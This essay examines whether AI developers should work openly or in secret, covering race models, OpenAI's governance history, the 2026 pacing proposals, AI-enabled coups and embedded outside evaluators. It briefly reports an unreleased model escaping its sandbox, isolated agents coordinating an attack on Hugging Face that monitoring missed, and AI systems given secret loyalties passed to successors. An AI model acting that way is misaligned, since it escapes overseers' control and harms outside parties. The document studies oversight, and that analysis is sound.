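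The model's results also depend on strong assumptions. It assumes that the first AI decides everything, so a losing team benefits only if the winner succeeds. If several AIs arrived within a year and none of them dominated, teams would have less reason to gamble. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, unlike Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who would cut safety further because he believed the danger was small. Finally, it assumes that more safety always means less speed. In reality, a team can read about a rival's safety technique and become safer without slowing down. This is one of the main benefits people hope for from openness, and the model leaves it out. The percentages are useful for seeing the direction of each change's effect, but they are not forecasts.

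### Secrecy as a cause of racing

*Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2016) makes nearly the opposite argument. It agrees that groups that feel they are behind may expose the public to risk to catch up, but argues that transparency would let the public see this happening and stop it. It also argues that information about military uses of AI would create pressure for treaties like those against biological and chemical weapons, and that researchers who regularly correct each other's code would come to see themselves as one community. *Transparent AGI* adds that a closed military AGI could easily start an arms race, because the weapons one group holds affect how many its rivals build.

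In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams can lack information but can't hold false beliefs, so the model leaves out races that start from false fears. American work on the atomic bomb, for example, began largely because scientists feared that Germany was ahead, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war. An open German programme might have eased that fear. But the Allies continued their project after learning this in late 1944, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it on moral grounds. Openness may therefore be better at preventing a race than at ending one that already has money and momentum.

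The comparison with weapons treaties is useful, though perhaps not in the way Goertzel and colleagues intended. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme for almost two decades. An agreement to slow down needs some way to check who is keeping to it, and open work is easier to check. But an inspector needs to know what a project is training and how capable it is, which doesn't require making the source code public.

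A developer that only fears being excluded has little reason to race if everyone will receive the finished system. The argument is much weaker for one that wants to be first for its own sake, or that expects a fast takeoff to give the first system control before others can use their copies.

### One Western project or several

Another way to avoid a race is to merge the competing projects, which Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this option for the United States and its allies. A single project would have no Western rivals, though its internal teams might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies too. Merging would also end any benefits of competition. Rival companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety work to appear responsible,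 and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause later. But China might pool its own in response and try harder to steal the result. A merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and if politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it hard to let it pause.

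In the model, if six teams with an enmity of 0.5 become two blocs with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 72% to 67%, assuming *µ* is 1 and everyone's capability is known. The extra hostility cancels most of the gain from having fewer competitors. This ignores any lead from pooled computing, which would help. Forethought found it very unclear whether merging would be good, but its best guess was that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project.

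### How rivals reacted to DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the closest thing to a test of how open publication affects a race. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Bostrom feared this reaction, but it is unclear whether openness caused it. OpenAI already had a comparable model and didn't need DeepSeek's method. The release showed how close DeepSeek had come, but a closed chatbot could have shown that too. The published weights and method mattered more to developers further back, who could now start from R1.

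Publication also failed to give people an accurate picture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that much of the reaction was wrong because people who had not followed the field mistook a cheap Chinese model for a break with the past, when costs had been falling all along. He responded with an essay supporting chip export controls. A year later Anthropic was still arguing that democracies should protect their lead in computing power and avoid making it easier for China's ruling party to catch up.

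An open release can push rivals to open up as well as speed up. Soon after R1 came out, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and the company released gpt-oss that August. R1's release did not noticeably reduce the enmity between the United States and China.

### The 2026 proposals to limit capability

By the summer of 2026, the leading laboratories were discussing the race in much the same terms as the model. In July, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described a dilemma in which each company is better off continuing, whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone slowed down. Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant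 to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI paused again in September, in its words "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Anthropic had long hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies competed on safety. In September, Amodei (2026) concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. In November, the company delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Raschka estimated that the best open model was then about 93 days behind the best closed ones, so a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a lead of that size.

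On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and promise not to cross one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other measurements, and published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026) responded "in kind" with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

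This exchange is modest evidence for Goertzel and Hibbard's view. Without publishing code or weights, two bitter rivals told each other something that laboratories rarely share, and the first visible result was more disclosure and an offer to work on common measures.

The figures proved awkward to use, though. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a page equally well, but one splits it into 500 tokens and the other into 650, the one using 650 has about 23% less error per token and looks closer to the limit. Kaplan objects that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same score for predicting text, but on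 a general measure of capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Kaplan also thinks companies could make their figures look worse without weakening the model, and that limiting the earlier text-prediction phase would push them into more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

Even with a perfect measure, the proposals would have had large gaps. Constantin notes that OpenAI named no first limit, no one to check compliance, and no penalty. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this absurdly small. Häggström supposed that six more generations might be enough to reach extremely capable AI, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days in total. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎*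 (2026) quotes a commenter who, even after the companies had published a few figures, suspected that both wanted protection from Google, open source and China.

The American lead over China may be far too short for the slowdown needed to make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that this slowdown would take many years, far longer than the lead. If so, no company can gain enough time by being ahead, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. The Center for American Progress reported that in September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's position as also conditional on China pausing. One laboratory stopping alone would achieve little, so laboratories in both countries would have to stop together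 and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

Such an agreement would also have to cover publication. OpenAI expects open models to keep approaching today's frontier. If every leading laboratory stopped at an agreed limit and one then released its weights, anyone with enough hardware could train the model further with reinforcement learning, including groups that had not signed the agreement. Those groups could then overtake the laboratories that kept to it.

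## Whether a small closed team can be trusted with the result

If a closed team keeps its secret and finishes before its rivals, it decides what the system does and whom it serves. Hibbard argues in *Open Source AI* that nobody should make such a decision in private. He reasons that most people can't write laws or run large companies, so they rely on agents such as politicians and directors. These agents may serve their own interests instead of the people's, which Hibbard calls corruption. People guard against it mainly through transparency, which lets them see what their agents decide and in what circumstances.

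Superhuman AI would affect everyone, so Hibbard thought that the people who design it and pay for it act for all of humanity "whether they like it or not". With so much at stake, they would be strongly tempted to serve their own interests. He concluded that law and public opinion should treat them as humanity's agents, and that they owe humanity transparency, including an open-source design.

Calling the builders agents stretches the word a little. Hibbard needed only the weaker claim that people exposed to a danger are entitled to know about it. If a company stores explosives, its neighbours can fairly ask what is in the warehouse, even though the company doesn't represent them.

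One objection is that the public has probably been safer because governments kept the details of nuclear weapons secret. Hibbard accepted this but thought AI was different. Using a nuclear weapon destroys productive capacity and makes leaders lose their legitimacy, so the elites who hold the secret have good reasons not to use it. A group that used a superhuman AI selfishly would gain power without destroying anything of value to itself, so self-interest would not restrain it, even though secrecy might still keep the AI from outsiders.

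### What overseers need to see

Hibbard's argument is weakest where it moves from transparency to open source. Bank examiners read confidential loan files, and drug regulators learn manufacturing secrets that rival companies never see. Hibbard himself had asked for something similar in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce regulations. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute.) Such an agency would need access to the design but would not need to publish it.

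Hibbard could reply that inspectors are agents too, and that a rich company may win them over. Open code has the advantage of letting people consult any expert they trust. But if the builders' client is all of humanity, they cannot inform the client without also informing every careless or hostile person.

Open code also reveals too little about the builders' conduct to support Hibbard's argument. A team could publish one design and run another, or publish honestly and then use the system to enrich itself. Reading the published code would not catch either. Someone would have to examine the team's machines, records and accounts, as an inspector with a right of entry could.

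### The case for a chosen team

Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard's critique is still a good statement of the case for a closed team. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world and that "the problem is people doing it by accident." He thought it was very hard to give an AI any intended set of values, but comparatively easy to choose a fair set. Someone who knew how to give an AI the values they intended could build one that represented the whole species, and he found it hard to believe they would use that skill for something "so small and mean" as company profits or military power. He argued that people without that knowledge would lose control of their AI whatever they wanted from it.

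If Yudkowsky was right, the public is safest when the builders are exceptionally skilled and careful. A closed team can at least select for these qualities by turning applicants away, while anyone can download open-source code. Yudkowsky also doubted that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. That is a reason to doubt Hibbard's agency, but also public review, since most readers would know less than the agency's inspectors.

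His assumption that deep understanding brings good intentions is the weak point. Skilled engineers have worked for terrible governments. Developers today can also train a model to follow instructions well enough to sell it while understanding little about how it works inside, so it already matters who gives the instructions.

A closed team can let outsiders criticise its goals while it keeps its code private. The Singularity Institute published its guidelines for a friendly AI, so Hibbard could object that they left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined. He warned that wealthy organisations would define them to suit themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was incomplete. Hibbard could find this flaw without the code, but he would have needed much more access to learn how the programmers eventually filled the gap.

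Goertzel and Pitt were sceptical of "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are "genuine saints", so choosing the team more carefully would not have satisfied them. A well-meaning team may still misjudge what other people want, and no outsider has the authority to correct it. Hibbard raised a similar worry when he asked whether the Institute meant its AI to take control of the world before governments could react.

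But strangers who download a public design are also self-appointed, so publication replaces one self-appointed group with many. That helps if the groups restrain each other, but not if the first to finish decides everything. Hibbard trusted strangers partly because of his experience with Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions that he released as open source in 1989. None of his fears about the release came true. He called this evidence anecdotal, and nobody could have used Vis5D to gain power over other people.

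### OpenAI's move from open to closed

OpenAI is a better test because its founders made their promises in advance and a lawsuit later exposed their private emails. In May 2015, according to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman suggested to Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The Decoder describes another email from that year in which Altman proposed a small elite team with five leaders, so the founders had a chosen team in mind from the beginning.

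The public announcement put more weight on openness. OpenAI (2015) said that, as a nonprofit, it could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and it would share any patents with the world. It also said that AI should be spread as widely and evenly as possible. The copy in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, has "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely". Within a month, Sutskever was arguing privately that OpenAI need not share its science.

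OpenAI (2024) published selected emails to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. By early 2017 the founders had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing. In the negotiations that followed, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he said this would change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman objected to "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and admitted that the prospect of making money had been driving their own decisions.

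OpenAI chose which emails to release while Musk was suing it, so the selection probably favours its side. But the admission about money reflects badly on the people who made it, which makes it more believable. These people had chosen each other to keep AI out of the wrong hands. As Hibbard would have predicted, in less than two years some of them feared that one of the group might become a dictator.

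OpenAI withdrew from openness gradually. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's tax filings and found that in 2018 it dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI wrote in its charter that year, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This is close to Hibbard's premise about agents, but OpenAI drew a different conclusion and expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns.

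In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that limited investors' returns. In 2023 it withheld the size, training data and training method of GPT-4. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) quotes the GPT-4 report as giving two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It also quotes Sutskever saying of the earlier policy of openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." Both reasons may have been sincere, but outsiders could not tell how much each one counted, because either concern would lead a company to withhold the same details.

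In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". It may have been right to stop being open, since publishing GPT-4 could have done more harm than good, but the public it claimed to serve had no say in the decision.

### Who oversees OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it fired Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who had voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not run the company without the people who supported him. A board supervising the team of ten would be in a similar position, because only the team would understand the design.

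OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

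Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general won. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. His testimony is evidence that insiders can restrain a closed company without publishing anything. However, the group found no sign that the committee had its own staff, and the committee's members work part-time.

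OpenAI's monitoring failed in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but said there was no need to stop it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Outsiders might have learned this from published incident reports, but not from the models' code.

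### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling it "a toss-up" whether the founders had created a charitable trust.

*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that at the spring 2026 trial, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

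OpenAI and Musk disagreed about when the alleged breach took place. The Daily Journal reports that OpenAI pointed to the for-profit arm it created in 2019, while Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. Anyone who relies on a team's promise to share could face the same difficulty. If a team retreats in small steps, it is hard to say which step broke the promise, and by the time its critics are sure, they may be too late to sue. Published code avoids this problem because the team can't take it back.

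### What departing staff reveal

A closed team's staff can warn the public even if its code stays secret, but they have not always been free to do so. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. That month it also dissolved the team it had set up to control superhuman AI, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by The Next Web.

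In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

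Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of this account. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that worry among employees generally rose with seniority.

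Huamani (2026) notes in *Gambling with our lives* that neither company replied immediately. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

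If Coxon is right about Anthropic, Yudkowsky's case for a chosen team is much weaker. Yudkowsky expected people who understood the danger to behave well, but by Coxon's account Anthropic's staff understand it and keep going, partly because each company thinks the others would be worse. In Anthropic's favour, its staff could say so in public and keep their jobs. Coxon was also able to warn a huge audience without releasing any code.

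Still, resignations are a poor substitute for inspection. Outsiders hear only from people willing to speak, usually after the decisions that upset them have been made, and can rarely check their claims about other people's motives. A team of ten may produce no warnings at all, since its members probably joined because they agreed with each other.

### How a few people could seize power

People who have seized power in a country have needed many others to help them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

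Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace people in the army or government with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which the systems might pass on when they help build their successors. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

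Open code would help most against exclusive use, because other groups could run the same system. It would help less against secret loyalties acquired in training, because researchers can't yet rule out a hidden goal in a model's weights. It would do almost nothing about an obedient army, because a government that owned the machines would still own them if the code were public.

Nobody has seized power this way, and Davidson and colleagues are writing about what future systems could do, so they cannot say how likely this is. But they identify a risk that good hiring won't remove. A single member of the team of ten could give the AI a secret loyalty without telling the others, who would catch it only if the team checked each other's work. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for such loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities, neither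 of which requires publishing everything.

### Whether open code spreads power

Open code can stop one group from having exclusive use of an AI only if others can afford to run it. In 2003, five years before he argued for open source, Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations. Each would cost as much as a million of the $5,000 desktops that researchers used. This was why he wanted regulation, and it suggests that open code would do more to help the public watch powerful organisations than to help it compete with them.

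Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) develop this objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, arguing that even the most open AI projects depend on computing power, data, labour and software tools that a few large companies dominate. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, and the two best-known software frameworks for building models came from Meta and Google. Those companies can benefit from openness because outsiders improve their tools and build products that fit their systems. Widder and colleagues agree that openness can make AI easier to examine and reuse, but they do not think openness alone will break up this concentration.

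In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg reported that developers who build on open models told Meta they wanted to train models on their own data, keep that data private, and avoid depending on a supplier that could change its model or its terms. Zuckerberg had an interest in saying so, since Meta was promoting Llama, but these benefits are real, and an organization doesn't need $5 billion to get them. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, or move it to another hosting company if the first one raises its prices.

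OpenAI now offers a different way of spreading power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he omits a third possibility, a range of competing providers. Customers who use a model on OpenAI's computers don't have to buy hardware, but OpenAI can watch what they do and cut them off. People who run open weights still depend on whoever sells them chips or rents them computers, but not on the model's developer.

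Open weights give everyone a capable model, but not the resources of a large laboratory. A company with 100,000 processors can still run 10,000 times as many copies as a group with ten. This hardly matters to someone who wants one good answer, but it matters a great deal in searching for software flaws or testing ideas for the next model, where more copies get more done. Open weights therefore spread the ability to use AI much more widely than the ability to control how it develops.

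If a seed AI needed a $5 billion machine, the ten people who designed it could not afford to run it. They would have to find a rich backer, as OpenAI's founders did, whether or not they published the code.

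## Opening some parts, to some people, at some stages

The team of ten could publish its goals and keep its code private, show the code to a few outsiders under an agreement, or publish the code in five years. Most real projects combine these approaches in some way. A combination can bring in outside criticism with less risk than full publication, but the team usually still decides what outsiders learn, which is what critics of closed teams dislike most.

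### Which parts to open

Bostrom judged the kinds of openness by two standards, the good of people alive now and the good of all future generations, which can conflict. People who might die before advanced AI arrives have a reason to accept some extra risk to get it sooner, but for future generations a delay of a few years matters far less than a permanent catastrophe. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was good by both standards. He was more doubtful about openness in source code, science and possibly capabilities, because of its effect on a race to develop advanced AI.

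He also considered deciding what to open based on its use. Nobody he knew of wanted to publish the code for autonomous weapons, for example. But basic AI research is rarely tied to one use. If the team of ten published a general learning method that could cure diseases, others could use the same method to design them.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, divided information about a project into strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and ethics board membership, and technical information, such as papers, data and code. Krakovna accepted Bostrom's view of strategic information but distinguished between kinds of technical information. Papers and data seemed safer to share than code, because a reader often can't reproduce a neural network from a paper alone, though coding agents have probably narrowed that gap since 2016. Publishing everything needed to run an AGI before anyone had tested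 it properly would be extremely unsafe, but publishing no code would make results hard to replicate and lose some safety benefits.

Krakovna's most interesting proposal was to publish the objective function, the code that specifies what the AI is trying to achieve, but not the optimisation code that makes the AI good at achieving it. The public could then judge whether the objective represented society's values, and a rogue group would still lack the optimisation code.

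This would suit a seed AI with explicit goals. It suits a language model less well, because the objective in the main phase of training is to predict text, and people can't tell from that objective what aims the model has learned. The nearest equivalent is the long descriptions that several developers publish of how they want their models to behave, but a model may not have learned to behave as described. Krakovna also admitted that outsiders would find it hard to verify how much an organisation was sharing, and recommended that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines.

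In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute might open-source tools, but not the AI itself. Laboratories now routinely do this. Anthropic, for example, has published Petri, a program that tests models for bad behaviour, but not Claude's weights. Outsiders have a reason to use a good tool and will find its faults as they do, which they wouldn't do for an obscure, half-built AI. But the faults that most worry the team of ten are in the core, which outsiders can't inspect.

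Giving tools away can also be profitable. Bostrom noted that a software firm might give away a program to increase demand for its support services. A laboratory's choice of what to open is therefore weak evidence of what it considers dangerous.

### Whether safety work can be separated from capability work

A team that wants to publish only its safety techniques needs a way to tell them apart from the rest of its work. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI from people's choices between pairs of its behaviours. They saw this as safety work because people often know what they want from an AI but can't write it down as a precise goal. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI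 then used the method to train ChatGPT, so one of the most successful pieces of safety research also helped start a commercial race.

This may be the usual pattern, because a careless developer will ignore a safety technique that only slows it down but adopt one that also makes its system more useful. The techniques that careless developers are most likely to adopt are therefore also the ones most likely to speed everyone up. Publishing such a technique can still be right, since it makes the careless developer's system safer too. But Bostrom's condition, that publication reveals little else, will often not be met.

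Some safety work is easier to publish on its own. A laboratory can describe how a model escaped from its sandbox, or how its monitors missed an attack, without explaining how it trained the model. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to publish separately, because a good set of hacking exercises for testing a model is also useful for training one. The team of ten would have more trouble than most, because how its system represents goals is both its main safety problem and part of its basic design.

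### Outside assessors inside laboratories

A team can also show nearly everything to a few chosen people, and the case for open development applies here too. Until recently, laboratories mostly let outsiders test a model when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A badly behaved model can do harm inside the company long before release. Tests of the final version could not have caught the models behind the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

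On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools.

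The new terms were better on paper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

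A developer can still redact the evidence for a reviewer's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. The earlier reviewers had stricter terms but had nothing redacted, probably because they had seen only one internal report and there was less to hide.

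The access was still worth having, because nobody who had read only the public version of Anthropic's report could have known how close its research speed-up was to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

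Outsiders have to take METR's word for much of this. In November the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. If even an elected committee can't see the evidence, the public's only representative in the arrangement is one the company picked.

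OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out two of the agreements. The table compares these with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| Assessor and laboratory | What the assessor can see | What the laboratory decides | What the assessor can publish |
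|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, and staff who can explain them | Whether to grant each request, and which evidence to redact | Its conclusions, and whether redactions affected them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Which staff can talk freely, and whether to confirm what they say | Two reports, including the limits of its work |
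| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents | Which Transluce employees take part, and whether to widen their access | A report on released models only |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses the insides of models, will work mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

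Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says it does not have it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

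Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Resignations have been one of the public's main sources of warnings about closed laboratories, and this rule restricts warnings from employees who stay. As a safeguard, Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. A long list of refusals would be informative even if nobody could explain them.

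Paying evaluators is another problem. Transluce accepts computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no money. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic also concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

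Assessors could suit the team of ten quite well, because a few experts could argue about the whole design while it is still easy to change. But each assessor could also leak it. If everyone who knew the design had a 1% chance of leaking it each year, adding six assessors would lower the chance of keeping it secret for five years from 61% to 45%.

### Giving a model to defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws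 in practice. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The chosen defenders therefore had about two months before ordinary customers got something similar. Their head start over attackers with unrestricted copies was probably longer. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, as AISI estimated in July, that head start would have lasted until sometime between August and November.

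A head start is useful only if defenders use it to fix their systems. A large software company can send out a fix within days, but a hospital with old equipment may need years to install it. Anthropic also decided who counted as a defender. Organisations it left out had to hope the chosen ones would fix the software both used. A government could choose instead, though it would probably favour its own country.

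The approach fits software because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. It is much harder to see how it would work for a seed AI, where somebody would have to use an early copy to make later copies harmless, and nobody knows how to do that.

### The withheld cryptographic methods

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. According to The Record, Britain's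 cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

So the companies published a warning without the method. People who run important systems can start replacing old cryptography, and attackers don't learn how to break it. But operators who don't know which algorithms are weak can't tell what to replace first, and they have to trust two companies and a few government agencies about the size of the danger.

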